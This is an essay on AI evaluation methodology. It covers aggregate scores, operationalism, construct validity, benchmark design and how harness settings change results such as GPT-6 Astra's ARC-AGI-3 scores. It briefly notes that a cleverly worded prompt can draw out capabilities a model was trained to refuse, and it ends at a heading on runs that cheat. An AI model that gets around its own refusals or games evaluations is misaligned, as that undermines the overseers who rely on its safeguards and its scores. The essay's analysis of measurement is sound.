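# Measuring AI capability: what a single aggregate score can and cannot show

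## What AI evaluation scores are, and what measurement requires

AI evaluation means testing artificial intelligence systems to find out what they can do. Most of the systems tested today are large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and can then answer questions, write software and, with the right tools, carry out longer jobs on a computer. The companies that build these models publish test results with each release. Other organisations run their own tests, rank the models and chart how the results change over the years. These rankings and charts very often use a single number for each model, and readers take a higher number to mean a more capable model.

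That reading is valid only if the number measures something. Physicists, psychologists and philosophers argued about what counts as measurement long before anyone tested a language model, and much of what they worked out applies to AI evaluation.

### Benchmarks, items and harnesses

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with rules for running and scoring an AI system on them. An item is one question or task, and items vary widely in size. HLE-Diamond, a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, has 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge, and a second language model checks whether each answer matches the correct one. FrontierCode 2.0, from the company Cognition, has only 132 items, but each requires a change to a real open-source software project, and the score depends on whether a maintainer would accept the change. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests and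 ranks models, runs each FrontierCode task three times. An attempt that fails any check marked as blocking scores zero.

A language model by itself only produces output such as text. It can edit a file or run a program only when it is connected to software that passes its commands to a computer and returns the results. This software and the tools, prompts and limits used to run the model on a benchmark make up the harness, which some testers call a "scaffold". For example, AA-Briefcase is a benchmark of office projects in which the model has to search through many spreadsheets, emails and transcripts. Artificial Analysis gives the model a tool for running code, an isolated computer with no internet access, and up to 500 turns to finish each task. With 50 turns, or with a web browser, the same model might well get a different score.

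A result applies only to a model in a particular harness at particular settings. The settings alone can change the score a lot. On Artificial Analysis's overall index, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, where "effort" controls how much the model reasons before answering. Running at maximum effort costs about ten times as much per task.

An aggregate score is one number computed from results on many items or many benchmarks. By this definition, the 46% that Claude Opus 5.5 gets on FrontierCode is an aggregate, since it summarizes 396 attempts. The aggregates most common in rankings and charts usually combine results from quite different kinds of task, and there are three main ways to do this.

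### Three kinds of aggregate score

The simplest aggregate score is an average over benchmarks. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines nine benchmarks in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge). FrontierCode has a weight of 15%, so Claude Opus 5.5's score of 46% on it adds 6.9 points to the model's total of 58. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort ranked first of 74 models with a score of 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* page. Its lead depends on the effort setting. At the "xhigh" level, Fable 5.2 and its rivals tie at 62, according to thezvi in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. An average is easy to understand, but models with very different strengths and weaknesses can have the same one. Raschka, who keeps a public gallery of model designs, lists Mistral Large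 4 with a total of 26.0 and category scores of 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general knowledge.

A second kind of aggregate is a fitted latent ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, assumes that each model has a single ability, not directly observed, that affects its results on many benchmarks. A statistical procedure then estimates the model abilities and benchmark difficulties that best reproduce those results. In September 2026 Epoch AI put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 167. That score has meaning only relative to other models and benchmarks on the same scale, and is not a percentage or a count of tasks.

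The third kind expresses ability in a unit from outside the test. METR, a research organisation that studies what AI systems can do on their own, uses human working time. It pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks and records how long they need. It then estimates an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task the system would complete with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. In May 2026, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The hours describe how long a task takes a person, and AI systems typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The tasks are mostly software engineering,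 machine learning and cybersecurity, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a system can do everything a person can do in two hours.

People use all three numbers to judge which model is the most capable, but a number can show this only if there is such a thing as capability to measure.

### Constructs and operations

Capability, intelligence, reasoning ability and coding ability are constructs, which are abstract properties that a test maker wants to measure but nobody can observe directly. An operationalisation is the procedure that turns a construct into something people can observe and score. For example, the psychologist Edward Tolman needed to control how hungry his rats were when he studied how they solved problems. He could not observe hunger, so he used the time since the last feeding, which he could work with in an experiment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's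 *Operationalism* (2009), Tolman did not deny that hunger is a subjective feeling.

The coding category of the Artificial Analysis index also combines two benchmarks, FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench 4.0. Terminal-Bench has 66 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands, and an automatic test suite decides whether it passed. When Artificial Analysis launched version 5 of the index in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led on FrontierCode with 46%, while Kimi K3.1 Pro led on Terminal-Bench with 67%. These results conflict about which model is the best coder only if coding ability is something over and above the two tests, and one influential view in the philosophy of science implies that it is not.

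The view that philosophers came to call operationalism comes from Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1946 for his work on high pressures. He reached pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him, at which every existing gauge broke down. He had to devise new ones, so he had a practical reason to ask what "pressure" meant where no instrument could yet measure it. (AI testers are in a somewhat similar position. METR's tasks stop providing a reliable measure at around 16 hours, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes evaluations in general as outpaced by the progress they were built to measure.) Bridgman gave his answer in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927): "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". On this view, knowing what length is means knowing how to measure it, and nothing more.

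Bridgman based his argument for this on special relativity. Physicists before Einstein assumed that two distant events either happen at the same time or do not, although nobody had specified a procedure for finding out. Special relativity showed that the answer depends on the procedure. Bridgman thought that if physicists had paid attention to their operations all along, they would never have needed that revolution. He applied the same reasoning to length. People measure a table with a ruler, and the distance to the Moon by timing light there and back. Because these are different sets of operations, he held that they define two concepts, which strictly should have two names. He allowed a single name for convenience, provided the two procedures give the same numbers, within experimental error, wherever both can be used.

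The main difficulty with operationalism is that every new test defines a new concept. Claude Opus 5.5 leads in FrontierCode ability and Kimi K3.1 Pro leads in Terminal-Bench ability, but no result on one test could count against a result on the other, or support it in any interesting sense, because the tests would measure different things. Some psychologists hoped to rescue operationalism by using several operations that converge on one concept. *Operationism again* argues that without a concept behind the operations, their convergence would mean no more than a thermometer in the mouth and a tape measure around the belly both reading 37. In a related objection, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Carl Hempel argued that science aims at a simple and unified account of the world, which an endless supply of separate concepts of length and temperature would make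 impossible.

These objections persuaded most philosophers, and Bridgman himself conceded in 1938 that equating meanings with operations was "obviously going too far when taken out of context". But part of his position survives, namely that whether two procedures measure the same aspect of reality has to be demonstrated rather than assumed. For length, the evidence is very strong, because rulers and light signals agree on distances that both can measure, and physics explains why they should. Nobody has a comparably strong theory of coding ability in language models, let alone of intelligence, so Bridgman's caution seems right here even if his theory of meaning is wrong.

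Bridgman's rule, that two measuring procedures should share a name only if they agree where both apply, is also a useful check on AI scores. On 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had a score of 66 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index at maximum effort, according to a post in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) puts the same model at 49 on version 5 of the index, ten points behind the leader. The obvious explanation is that the test changed, since version 5 alone added two benchmarks, upgraded three and dropped three. The old and new procedures differ by 17 points on the same model, so by Bridgman's rule they should not share a name. Artificial Analysis does number the versions of its index, and it launched a separate Progress Index for following models over time, but readers can't tell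 which procedure produced a score if it is quoted from "the Intelligence Index" without the version.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when repeated. Validity is whether the result supports the conclusion people draw from it. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too heavy is perfectly reliable, but it gives the wrong weight every time, showing 72 kilos for a person who weighs 70. For tests of abstract properties, or constructs, the usual term is construct validity, which is how well evidence and theory support interpreting a score as a measure of the construct.

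If a scale reads two kilos too high, repeated weighing will not reveal the error. Finding it requires a second scale or an object of known weight. Whether the error matters also depends on the conclusion drawn from the readings. The scale still ranks people correctly by weight, and if someone loses three kilos, the reading falls by three. But the readings are unsuitable for calculating a drug dose from body weight or for comparing ratios. A four-kilo cat and a two-kilo rabbit would read as six and four kilos, so the cat would appear one and a half times as heavy as the rabbit when it is twice as heavy.

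A strict operationalist could not say that the scale is wrong. If the procedure defines the concept, then 72 is the "weight on this scale" by definition, and the method is automatically valid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this point to Donald Gillies. Realists about measurement, who hold that quantities have values whether or not anyone measures them, count it as a strong argument for their side. They define error as the difference between the measured value and the real one. If there were no real value, it would be hard to explain what scientists mean by error or why they work so hard to reduce it. Eran Tal surveys the debate in the encyclopedia's *Measurement in Science*.

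For AI benchmarks, reliability is easier to improve than validity. Artificial Analysis asks a model each research-level physics question in its index five times, and METR makes six independent runs of each task. Repeats reduce the influence of chance, but they don't correct the error from a wrong answer key or from a question whose answer appeared in the model's training data, because that error recurs in every run.

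*Measurement in Science* also distinguishes an instrument's reading from a measurement outcome. A reading, such as the digits on a display, is a fact about the instrument, while an outcome is a claim about the object being measured, for example that its mass is 20 grams, give or take 1 gram, with a probability of 68%. Getting from the reading to the outcome takes assumptions and corrections. A measuring rod changes length with temperature, so a careful measurement of length has to allow for the temperature of the room. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 65 is a reading. Claims that Fable 5.2 is the most capable model, or that it could take over a particular job, are about the model and need a supporting argument.

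The argument has several steps. Someone names a capability, such as coding, and writes or collects items that seem to require it, such as 132 changes to open-source projects. They run a model on the items in some harness and score the results. They combine those scores with scores from other tasks, either with a fixed weight, such as 15% of the total, or by a statistical procedure, and choose a scale for the result, such as points out of 100, an ability estimate, or hours. They then plot the results for successive models against release dates to get a trend. Finally, someone makes a claim about use, perhaps that models will soon do most of a programmer's work. An error at an early step affects all the later ones. If the 132 items leave out most of what programmers do, choosing the weights, scale or trend line carefully won't correct the omission.

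## From a named capability to a set of test items

Anyone who wants to test a model for reasoning must first decide which questions count as reasoning questions. People use the word for proving a theorem, working out why a car won't start, and finding the flaw in a legal argument. No test covers all of this, and two teams that choose different questions can give the same model very different scores for "reasoning".

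Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a scheme from the social sciences that goes from a word to a score in four stages. The background concept is the full range of meanings people give the word. The systematised concept is one explicit definition, which states what to observe and how to combine the observations into an amount of the thing being measured. The measurement instrument is the set of procedures and materials used to apply the definition, such as scoring rules and instructions for human graders. The measurements are the resulting numbers.

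Suppose a team wants to test reasoning and settles on deduction, which it defines as judging whether a conclusion follows from stated premises, regardless of whether the conclusion is true. The team also has to decide what to count. It might record whether the model judges each argument correctly, and score two-step arguments separately from ten-step ones. It now has a systematised concept. It then writes the answer key, the prompt and the scoring rule. It also has to specify which population of arguments the test represents and how it will sample, say, 500 of them, because this determines how far the result generalises. Finally, it runs a model and gets its measurements, perhaps 83% on the short arguments and 41% on the long ones.

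Keeping the definition separate from the instrument helps distinguish two kinds of dispute. A lawyer who thinks deduction is too narrow to be called "reasoning" objects to the definition, while a logician who finds a wrong answer in the key objects to the instrument. Correcting the key would not resolve the lawyer's objection. Wallach and colleagues also point out that the lawyer can debate the definition without being able to read the team's code. In practice, teams move back and forth between the stages, since a team that finds its definition too expensive to test may have to narrow it.

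### What goes missing without a definition

According to Wallach and colleagues, machine learning researchers often jump from the background concept straight to the instrument. One of their examples is StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks of stereotyping in language models. The makers gave only high-level definitions of a stereotype and relied on crowdworkers, who had to use their own understanding of the word. One worker might think that a true generalisation about a group can't be a stereotype, while another thinks it can. The benchmark mixes both views, so nobody can say exactly what a score on it measures.

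Benchmarks of mathematical reasoning have a milder form of the problem. The MATH paper refers to "problem-solving abilities" and the FrontierMath paper to "AI's potential contributions to mathematical research", which are quite different things to measure. Some test makers also check only the final answer, while others check each step or whether the steps are redundant. A model that reaches the right answer through a faulty step would pass if only the answer were checked, but fail if each step were. Either choice could be sensible, but a reader who sees only "mathematical reasoning: 80%" can't tell which one the test makers chose.

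Without a definition of the capability, it's also hard to show that a benchmark measures it badly. Wallach and colleagues cite evidence that scores on some mathematical benchmarks correlate with how often particular numbers occur in a model's training data. If the makers had defined mathematical reasoning as a skill that doesn't depend on which numbers a problem contains, this correlation would count against the benchmarks. Without a definition, a defender can reply that fluency with common numbers is part of mathematical skill.

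The most common problem is probably construct underrepresentation, where a test leaves out relevant parts of the capability it is meant to measure. Suppose reasoning consists of deduction, induction and planning in equal parts. Model A scores 90, 40 and 40 on these, and model B scores 70 on each. B is the better reasoner by this definition, averaging 70 to A's 57, but a benchmark made up only of deduction puzzles would put A ahead by 20 points.

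Tests can also measure things that don't belong to the construct. For example, a benchmark that requires answers in a strict format partly measures how well a model follows formatting instructions.

### The argument against "general" benchmarks

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) started much of the debate about these problems in AI. The title comes from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that supposedly holds everything in the world. The museum has rooms for carrots and for things you find on a wall, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outdoors. Raji and colleagues think that benchmarks of "visual understanding" or "language understanding" similarly claim to cover more than they can contain.

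ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that became the standard test of image recognition. One of its creators later described it as an attempt to map the entire world of objects. Its categories came from twelve branches of WordNet, a database of English words that other researchers had built for another purpose. In the 2011 version, 45% of the images came from the United States and about 1% from China. GLUE, a set of English-language tasks, was supposed to measure general language understanding. Its makers informally asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals, and cut the list mainly on practical grounds, such as licensing and whether models still had room to improve. The final set didn't systematically cover the skills that understanding requires, and it neglected negation and what speakers imply beyond their literal words.

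Raji and colleagues object mostly to the conclusions people drew from the scores. In January 2021 Microsoft described its DeBERTa model's result on SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, as an important milestone toward general AI. Raji and colleagues accept that a good GLUE score shows that a model can perform well across the included tasks, but they deny that this amounts to understanding language in general.

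Their evidence that convenience shaped ImageNet and GLUE is strong. They also make the more ambitious claim that no dataset could measure a general capability, because every dataset is finite and reflects somebody's point of view. Finiteness alone doesn't establish this. An examiner can learn something about how a person will drive elsewhere from a test covering a few miles of road, because examiners know fairly well what driving involves and can choose the route accordingly. GLUE's creators had no comparable account of language understanding to guide their choice of tasks. So the argument is strongest where the systematised concept is missing. The choice of tasks would also matter less if scores on very different benchmarks rose and fell together.

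Raji and colleagues want researchers to keep benchmarks for concrete, well-scoped tasks and to study broad abilities by other means. These include systematically developed test items, close analysis of a system's errors, and experiments that remove one component at a time to see what it contributes. Raji and colleagues don't think that adding more tasks to a benchmark would help it measure broad abilities.

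### Three accounts of construct validity

A team that has defined reasoning and built a test from the definition still needs a way to show that the test measures reasoning. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about what would show this, and *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three of their accounts. A hypothetical case helps show how they differ. A model scores 95% on a set of logic puzzles, and the puzzles and their answers turn out to have been in its training data.

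Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955 that a construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, the set of lawlike relations that connect it to other constructs and to observations. A test is valid to the extent that its scores fit these relations. For example, psychologists expect people who reason well to have good working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it. They expect reasoning to be roughly independent of emotional intelligence. In the puzzle case, the score of 95% would probably be inconsistent with the network, because the model would do much worse on new puzzles and on other tests that should correlate with reasoning.

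Samuel Messick, and later Michael Kane, treated validity as a property of how a score is interpreted and used, so for them it makes little sense to call a test valid without saying what someone wants to conclude from it. The 95% supports the conclusion that the model can answer these particular puzzles, but not that it will solve new ones. The first conclusion might be enough for a company whose customers never ask anything else. Messick also counted the ethical consequences of using a test as part of validity, and critics object that this makes the concept so broad that nobody can say how to establish it.

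Denny Borsboom and colleagues set a stricter condition in 2004. The attribute must exist, and differences in it must cause the differences in scores. A bathroom scale meets this condition because a heavier person pushes it down further. The puzzle score fails as a measure of reasoning because memorised answers produced it, however well it correlates with anything else. Borsboom's verdict seems the most direct of the three in this case.

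Borsboom's condition is hard to satisfy for a language model, because it requires showing that the model contains something that is reasoning and that this thing produces the scores. Researchers have traced some narrow behaviours, such as doing addition or recalling facts about Paris, to particular mechanisms inside models. Freiesleben considers this evidence too fragmentary to support claims about anything as broad as reasoning. A defender of the causal account could reserve capability words for humans, but Freiesleben finds this too restrictive, because such words help people describe and predict what models do. The defender could also identify a capability with the behaviour itself. That would leave only a pattern of correlations, which is roughly what Cronbach and Meehl started with, because a model's behaviour on one kind of task doesn't cause its behaviour on another.

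This shows that nobody can currently meet Borsboom's standard for reasoning in a language model, but the standard could still be right. Someone who accepts it could conclude that nobody has yet shown that reasoning benchmarks measure reasoning. Freiesleben argues on practical grounds that the vocabulary is useful enough to keep, but that people need to use it with some discipline in the meantime.

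Freiesleben objects that Messick and Kane offer little help in working out what reasoning is. Kane himself accepted that conclusions about theoretical constructs typically need a network to support them. Freiesleben therefore chooses the network account as the foundation for research on model capabilities, but he expects Messick and Kane's concerns to matter more once people argue about the legal and ethical use of scores.

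Freiesleben's case seems weaker as a general rule, because how much of a theoretical network a test needs depends on the claim. Even without a theory of coding ability, a FrontierCode score can support a claim about whether maintainers would accept a model's changes, provided the items resemble those changes. Freiesleben's case is much stronger for the claim that the same score shows "reasoning", because there is no such outcome to check that claim against.

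### Borrowing a network from human psychology

Freiesleben wants researchers to draw up the network before they write any items. For reasoning, he starts from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which psychologists developed to describe human cognitive abilities on three levels. Narrow tasks, such as continuing a sequence, judging a syllogism or planning several steps ahead, are at the bottom. Broad capabilities, including reasoning, processing speed and working memory, are in the middle. A single general factor, often interpreted as general intelligence, is at the top. Psychologists use this factor to explain why the capabilities correlate across people.

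The next step is to build a benchmark for each narrow task. An item for sequence continuation might give the numbers 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, with 21 as the only correct answer. If two teams independently build benchmarks for the same task, scores on the two benchmarks should correlate strongly. The reasoning score is then a weighted average of the scores on the reasoning tasks. Listing the tasks helps against construct underrepresentation, because anyone can compare the list with the items and see what is missing.

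Freiesleben doesn't consider an average of the right tasks enough. Researchers also have to score many models on reasoning, working memory and other capabilities, then check whether the correlations between the scores match those the network predicts. A reasoning benchmark whose scores correlated strongly with emotional intelligence would be suspect, even if every item looked like a reasoning problem.

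The relations between abilities in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model come from studies of people, and they may not hold for a system with a completely different construction and history. Freiesleben cites studies suggesting that some language models score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, a mismatch one wouldn't expect from the human model. He grants that the relations may be different for language models, but he still prefers to begin with the human model, partly because it is mature and well supported, and partly because readers will understand "reasoning" as they would when it describes a person.

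I agree that readers should know when a high score for "reasoning" comes without the abilities that people associate with good reasoning, and checking against the human network would reveal this. But it's unclear what researchers should do after finding a mismatch. They can blame the benchmark or revise the network, and the data alone aren't enough to decide between them. Freiesleben would usually doubt the benchmark first, since benchmark design is still immature. But if researchers always did so, they would never conclude that the human network is wrong about machines. Revising the network creates a different problem. On this account, it changes what "reasoning" means, so scores from before and after the revision no longer measure quite the same construct.

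Borsboom raised a deeper objection, that a network gives a term meaning but not reference. It describes how the term relates to other terms without picking out a real property that the term names, and few psychological terms have relations distinctive enough to identify them. Freiesleben replies that the networks psychologists use are thin because it is hard to test the same people on dozens of constructs. Running another hundred tests on the same language model is comparatively easy, so researchers could build much richer networks for models than they have for people.

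Richer networks would rule out more candidates, but they might not rule out all the wrong ones. Suppose companies that train their models heavily on logic problems also tend to train them heavily on memory tasks. Reasoning and working memory scores would then correlate as predicted, but because of the companies' training habits rather than any relation between two abilities. Freiesleben accepts that coherence with a network falls short of Borsboom's causal standard. He claims only that it partly justifies using the vocabulary of human psychology, which seems about right.

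### What it is for a model to have a capability

All three accounts concern what a score measures. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin use philosophers' work on human abilities to address the further question of what it means to say that a model *can* do something.

One example is a man who says he can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. He could get one vase right by luck, so a test should use many. He could also get many wrong because the room is dark, so failure doesn't prove that he lacks the ability. This suggests that a model has a capability if it reliably succeeds under some set of conditions, which include the prompt and most of the harness.

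That isn't enough, because reliable success can be a coincidence. Perhaps the man has seen all these vases before and remembers the labels, or is just picking out the vases in the best condition, which happen to be the genuine ones. Something similar happened with BERT, an early language model that did well on tests of whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Much of its success came from three rules of thumb, one of which was to accept a conclusion if it shared enough words with the premises. When researchers wrote items for which these rules gave the wrong answer, BERT's performance dropped.

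Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition. Roughly, a model has a capability to do something just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". A model counts as trying to add two numbers if the best explanation of its output is addition, rather than guessing or repeating something from memory. This doesn't require the model to have intentions.

A tester can check whether a model is adding by varying the question. Suppose the model answers 57 when asked for 23 plus 34. If it is adding, its answer should change when 23 is replaced with 24 and stay the same when the question is reworded as "the sum of 23 and 34". A model told to output 57 whatever the question would also get the original question right, but its answer wouldn't change with the numbers, so the correct answer wouldn't be evidence that it can add.

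The condition also affects how to read a low score. A model trained to refuse requests for hate speech may produce none on a benchmark. On this analysis, it has mostly stopped trying, and a cleverly worded prompt may show that it still has the capability. For similar reasons, Harding and Sharadin think a fair comparison may need different prompts for different models, since the same prompt can hold one model back more than another. They would exclude prompts that give the answer away, because then the model succeeds without trying in the relevant sense.

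The analysis handles some cases badly. If training made a model refuse under every possible prompt, most people would probably say it had lost the capability, yet it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. The test of changing the input also works much better for addition than for translation, where almost any change to the text changes the task. And someone must decide what counts as success before the analysis can begin. It can help establish that a model can judge syllogisms, but the people who define the construct still have to decide whether judging syllogisms is reasoning.

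### What benchmark makers report

For several years the critics argued mostly from examples. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) checked how common the problems are by reviewing 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models. Raji co-wrote the review, which builds on her group's 2021 definition of a benchmark.

Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, none later than 2024. A keyword search left 2,189. They used a small language model, GPT-4o mini, to discard articles that clearly didn't fit, which left 522. Human reviewers then cut these to 445. A team of 29 experts answered 21 questions about each article, covering how its authors defined what they were measuring, chose tasks, scored answers and defended their claims.

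Most articles (78.2%) defined what they were trying to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, meaning that the term had many possible definitions or no clear one. So only about 41% of the articles gave a widely agreed definition. A contested definition is still much better than none, because it tells readers which meaning the makers chose.

The reviewers found that 61.2% of the benchmarks targeted a composite of abilities, such as "agentic capabilities", which might include recognising what a user wants and producing output in the right structure. A single unified ability was the target of 36.5%. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the parts of a composite separately where possible. Two models with opposite strengths can get the same total on one benchmark, just as they can get the same average over several.

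Just over half of the articles, 53.4%, offered evidence of construct validity. This count is fairly generous, because it includes articles whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better than earlier ones. Only 35.2% compared their benchmark with others that target something similar, one of the basic checks that the network account calls for. Even fewer, 16.0%, used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, so readers couldn't tell from most of the articles whether a small lead was more than chance.

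The makers also often chose items for convenience. In 12.3% of cases they relied entirely on datasets that were easy to get, and in many others they did so in part. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to handle by hand, so a model's score on them may not predict how well it handles large numbers.

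The percentages are less exact than their decimal places suggest. When two reviewers independently coded the same 46 articles, their average agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o mini discarded 1,667 articles on its own, after the team had checked its judgement against human labels on a sample of 50. The review also excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and all work from 2025 and 2026. Still, the 16% figure would have to be far off for the true share to be a majority.

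A benchmark can fall short of several recommendations and still be useful. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, is generally valid for measuring performance on such problems. Its makers wrote new questions, described the task clearly and reported results over several runs. They didn't analyse the models' errors, and training data has probably inflated scores over time. Treating the scores as a measure of "logical reasoning" is doubtful, because solving the problems also requires reading comprehension and arithmetic.

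GSM8K is relevant to the conclusion in *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) that many benchmarks are largely useless because they lack validity evidence. The review does not support so strong a conclusion, since a benchmark may measure its target well even if its makers never showed that it does. Without that evidence, though, readers can't tell the good benchmarks from the bad.

The criticism is now mainstream. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) describes the 2021 argument by Raji and colleagues as a central reference point in the debate. Researchers also have fairly detailed guidance, including the four stages of Wallach and colleagues and a checklist that accompanies the review of 445 benchmarks. But benchmarks have lost little of their influence, according to Branford and Kraft, partly because there is no better alternative and partly because whoever tops a leaderboard gains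 prestige, citations and trust. If they are right, guidance on definitions will change practice slowly, because a developer benefits from a high score on a famous benchmark whether or not anyone has shown what the benchmark measures.

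## How a single run becomes a score

After a team writes its test items, it has to decide how a model will take them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) gives some of the rules for a set of research-level mathematics problems. The model gets each problem inside a longer prompt that states what type of answer to give and which Python libraries are available. It can run programs, with a limit of 30 seconds per call, and has to submit its answer through a separate tool.

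A model can score zero on a problem because the mathematics was too hard for it, because it needed a program that runs for 40 seconds and the time limit was shorter, or because it gave the right answer and the answer key was wrong. A zero therefore doesn't show that the model is unable to solve the problem. A pass does show that it can solve the problem under some conditions, provided it didn't guess or remember the answer.

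### The choices between an item and a pass

Jo and Wilson (2026) point out in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* that benchmark makers usually write only one phrasing of each question. Language models are sensitive to changes in wording and formatting, so a score partly reflects how a model reacts to the makers' style.

Testers also choose tools and a budget. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that makes puzzle benchmarks, turns tools off by default and never enables web search, because searches could leak its unpublished puzzles. Epoch AI has allowed web search on FrontierMath, because the problems aren't public and it considers looking up papers legitimate. METR limits time and tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), then checks whether the model had enough tokens. It also tries harnesses on a small separate set of tasks and fixes failures that seem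 to come from the setup, so it scores each model in a harness somewhat adapted to that model.

The number of attempts can matter as much as the tools. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports two runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, one in the web app and one in Epoch's own harness. Each run solved six of 48 problems (13%), and together they solved eight (17%). If a model has a chance $p$ of solving an item on each independent try, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ tries is $1-(1-p)^k$. A 30% chance per try becomes 51% with two tries and 88% with six. The 88% is a sensible figure for someone who can easily recognise a correct answer, but someone who has to use the first answer has only a 30% chance of it being right.

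An automatic test, a person or a language model then grades the result. Automatic tests grade the same result the same way every time, although the grade may be wrong. Human graders and language models can disagree with each other, and researchers often don't report how much. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents, which are systems that act over many steps. Of those papers, 26 gave no measure of agreement that corrects for chance. Caban picked the papers to cover known problems, so the share for the whole field could be quite different. In some tests, the agent also talks to a simulated customer played by another language model. In one experiment that Caban cites, success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer.

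Every score reflects both the model and the harness it runs in. Testers can either use the same harness for all models or give each model one that suits it, and these approaches can produce very different results.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is ARC Prize's set of turn-based games. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal. A model's score depends on how efficiently it plays as well as on whether it finishes. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the launch version compared a model with the second-best of ten first-time human players. The score for a level was the number of actions the human took divided by the number the model took, squared and capped at 1. A model that needed 20 actions where the human needed 10 would therefore get 25% for the level. This scoring explains why the average human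 tester would score 48% on the public games, by OpenAI's estimate, even though people have solved every game.

On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize published the model's ARC-AGI-3 results in two harnesses. Its best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, at different levels of reasoning effort. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists all twelve results.

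| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harnesses differ mainly in what they keep from earlier in the run. The Standard harness keeps whatever notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the private reasoning the model produces before each action, and when the conversation gets long, it replaces older material with a summary, a process called compaction.

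OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained in July why this matters. When ARC Prize tested OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, its harness discarded the private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model could see recent moves and brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each turn. Retaining the reasoning and using compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while producing about a sixth of the output. OpenAI benefits from this explanation and ran the comparison itself, but ARC Prize ran Astra both ways and found an even larger gap.

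ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same minimal conditions, and it thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games that way. It uses the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model performs with the memory features its developer built for it. The Provider Adapter score is closer to what a customer using those features would get. The Standard score is better for comparing companies' models, although the Standard harness discards earlier reasoning, which lowers the scores more for models whose training relied on keeping it.

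The other column shows that Astra's 62.7% doesn't mean it couldn't work out the remaining games, though a reader who saw only that score might think so. The low score does suggest that Astra is worse at deciding what to write down for itself, which may be a real weakness, but a much narrower one.

Whether a harness could let any model pass depends on what the harness contains. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general settings open to all users, provided that testers report the settings and costs. An earlier test supports his distinction. With a harness hand-crafted for a known game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The Provider Adapter contains no strategies for particular games, so Astra's 99.9% is much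 better evidence about the model.

Comparing scores across the two harnesses makes progress look larger than it was. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's 99.9% spread alongside Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW had printed that comparison too. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, so the gain over Sol was about 55 points rather than 92.

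Even the budget for a run is unclear. ARC Prize's testing policy caps each run at $10,000, but the published costs of Astra's runs range from $17,332 to $49,791, so that cap can't have applied to them.

### What to do with runs that cheat

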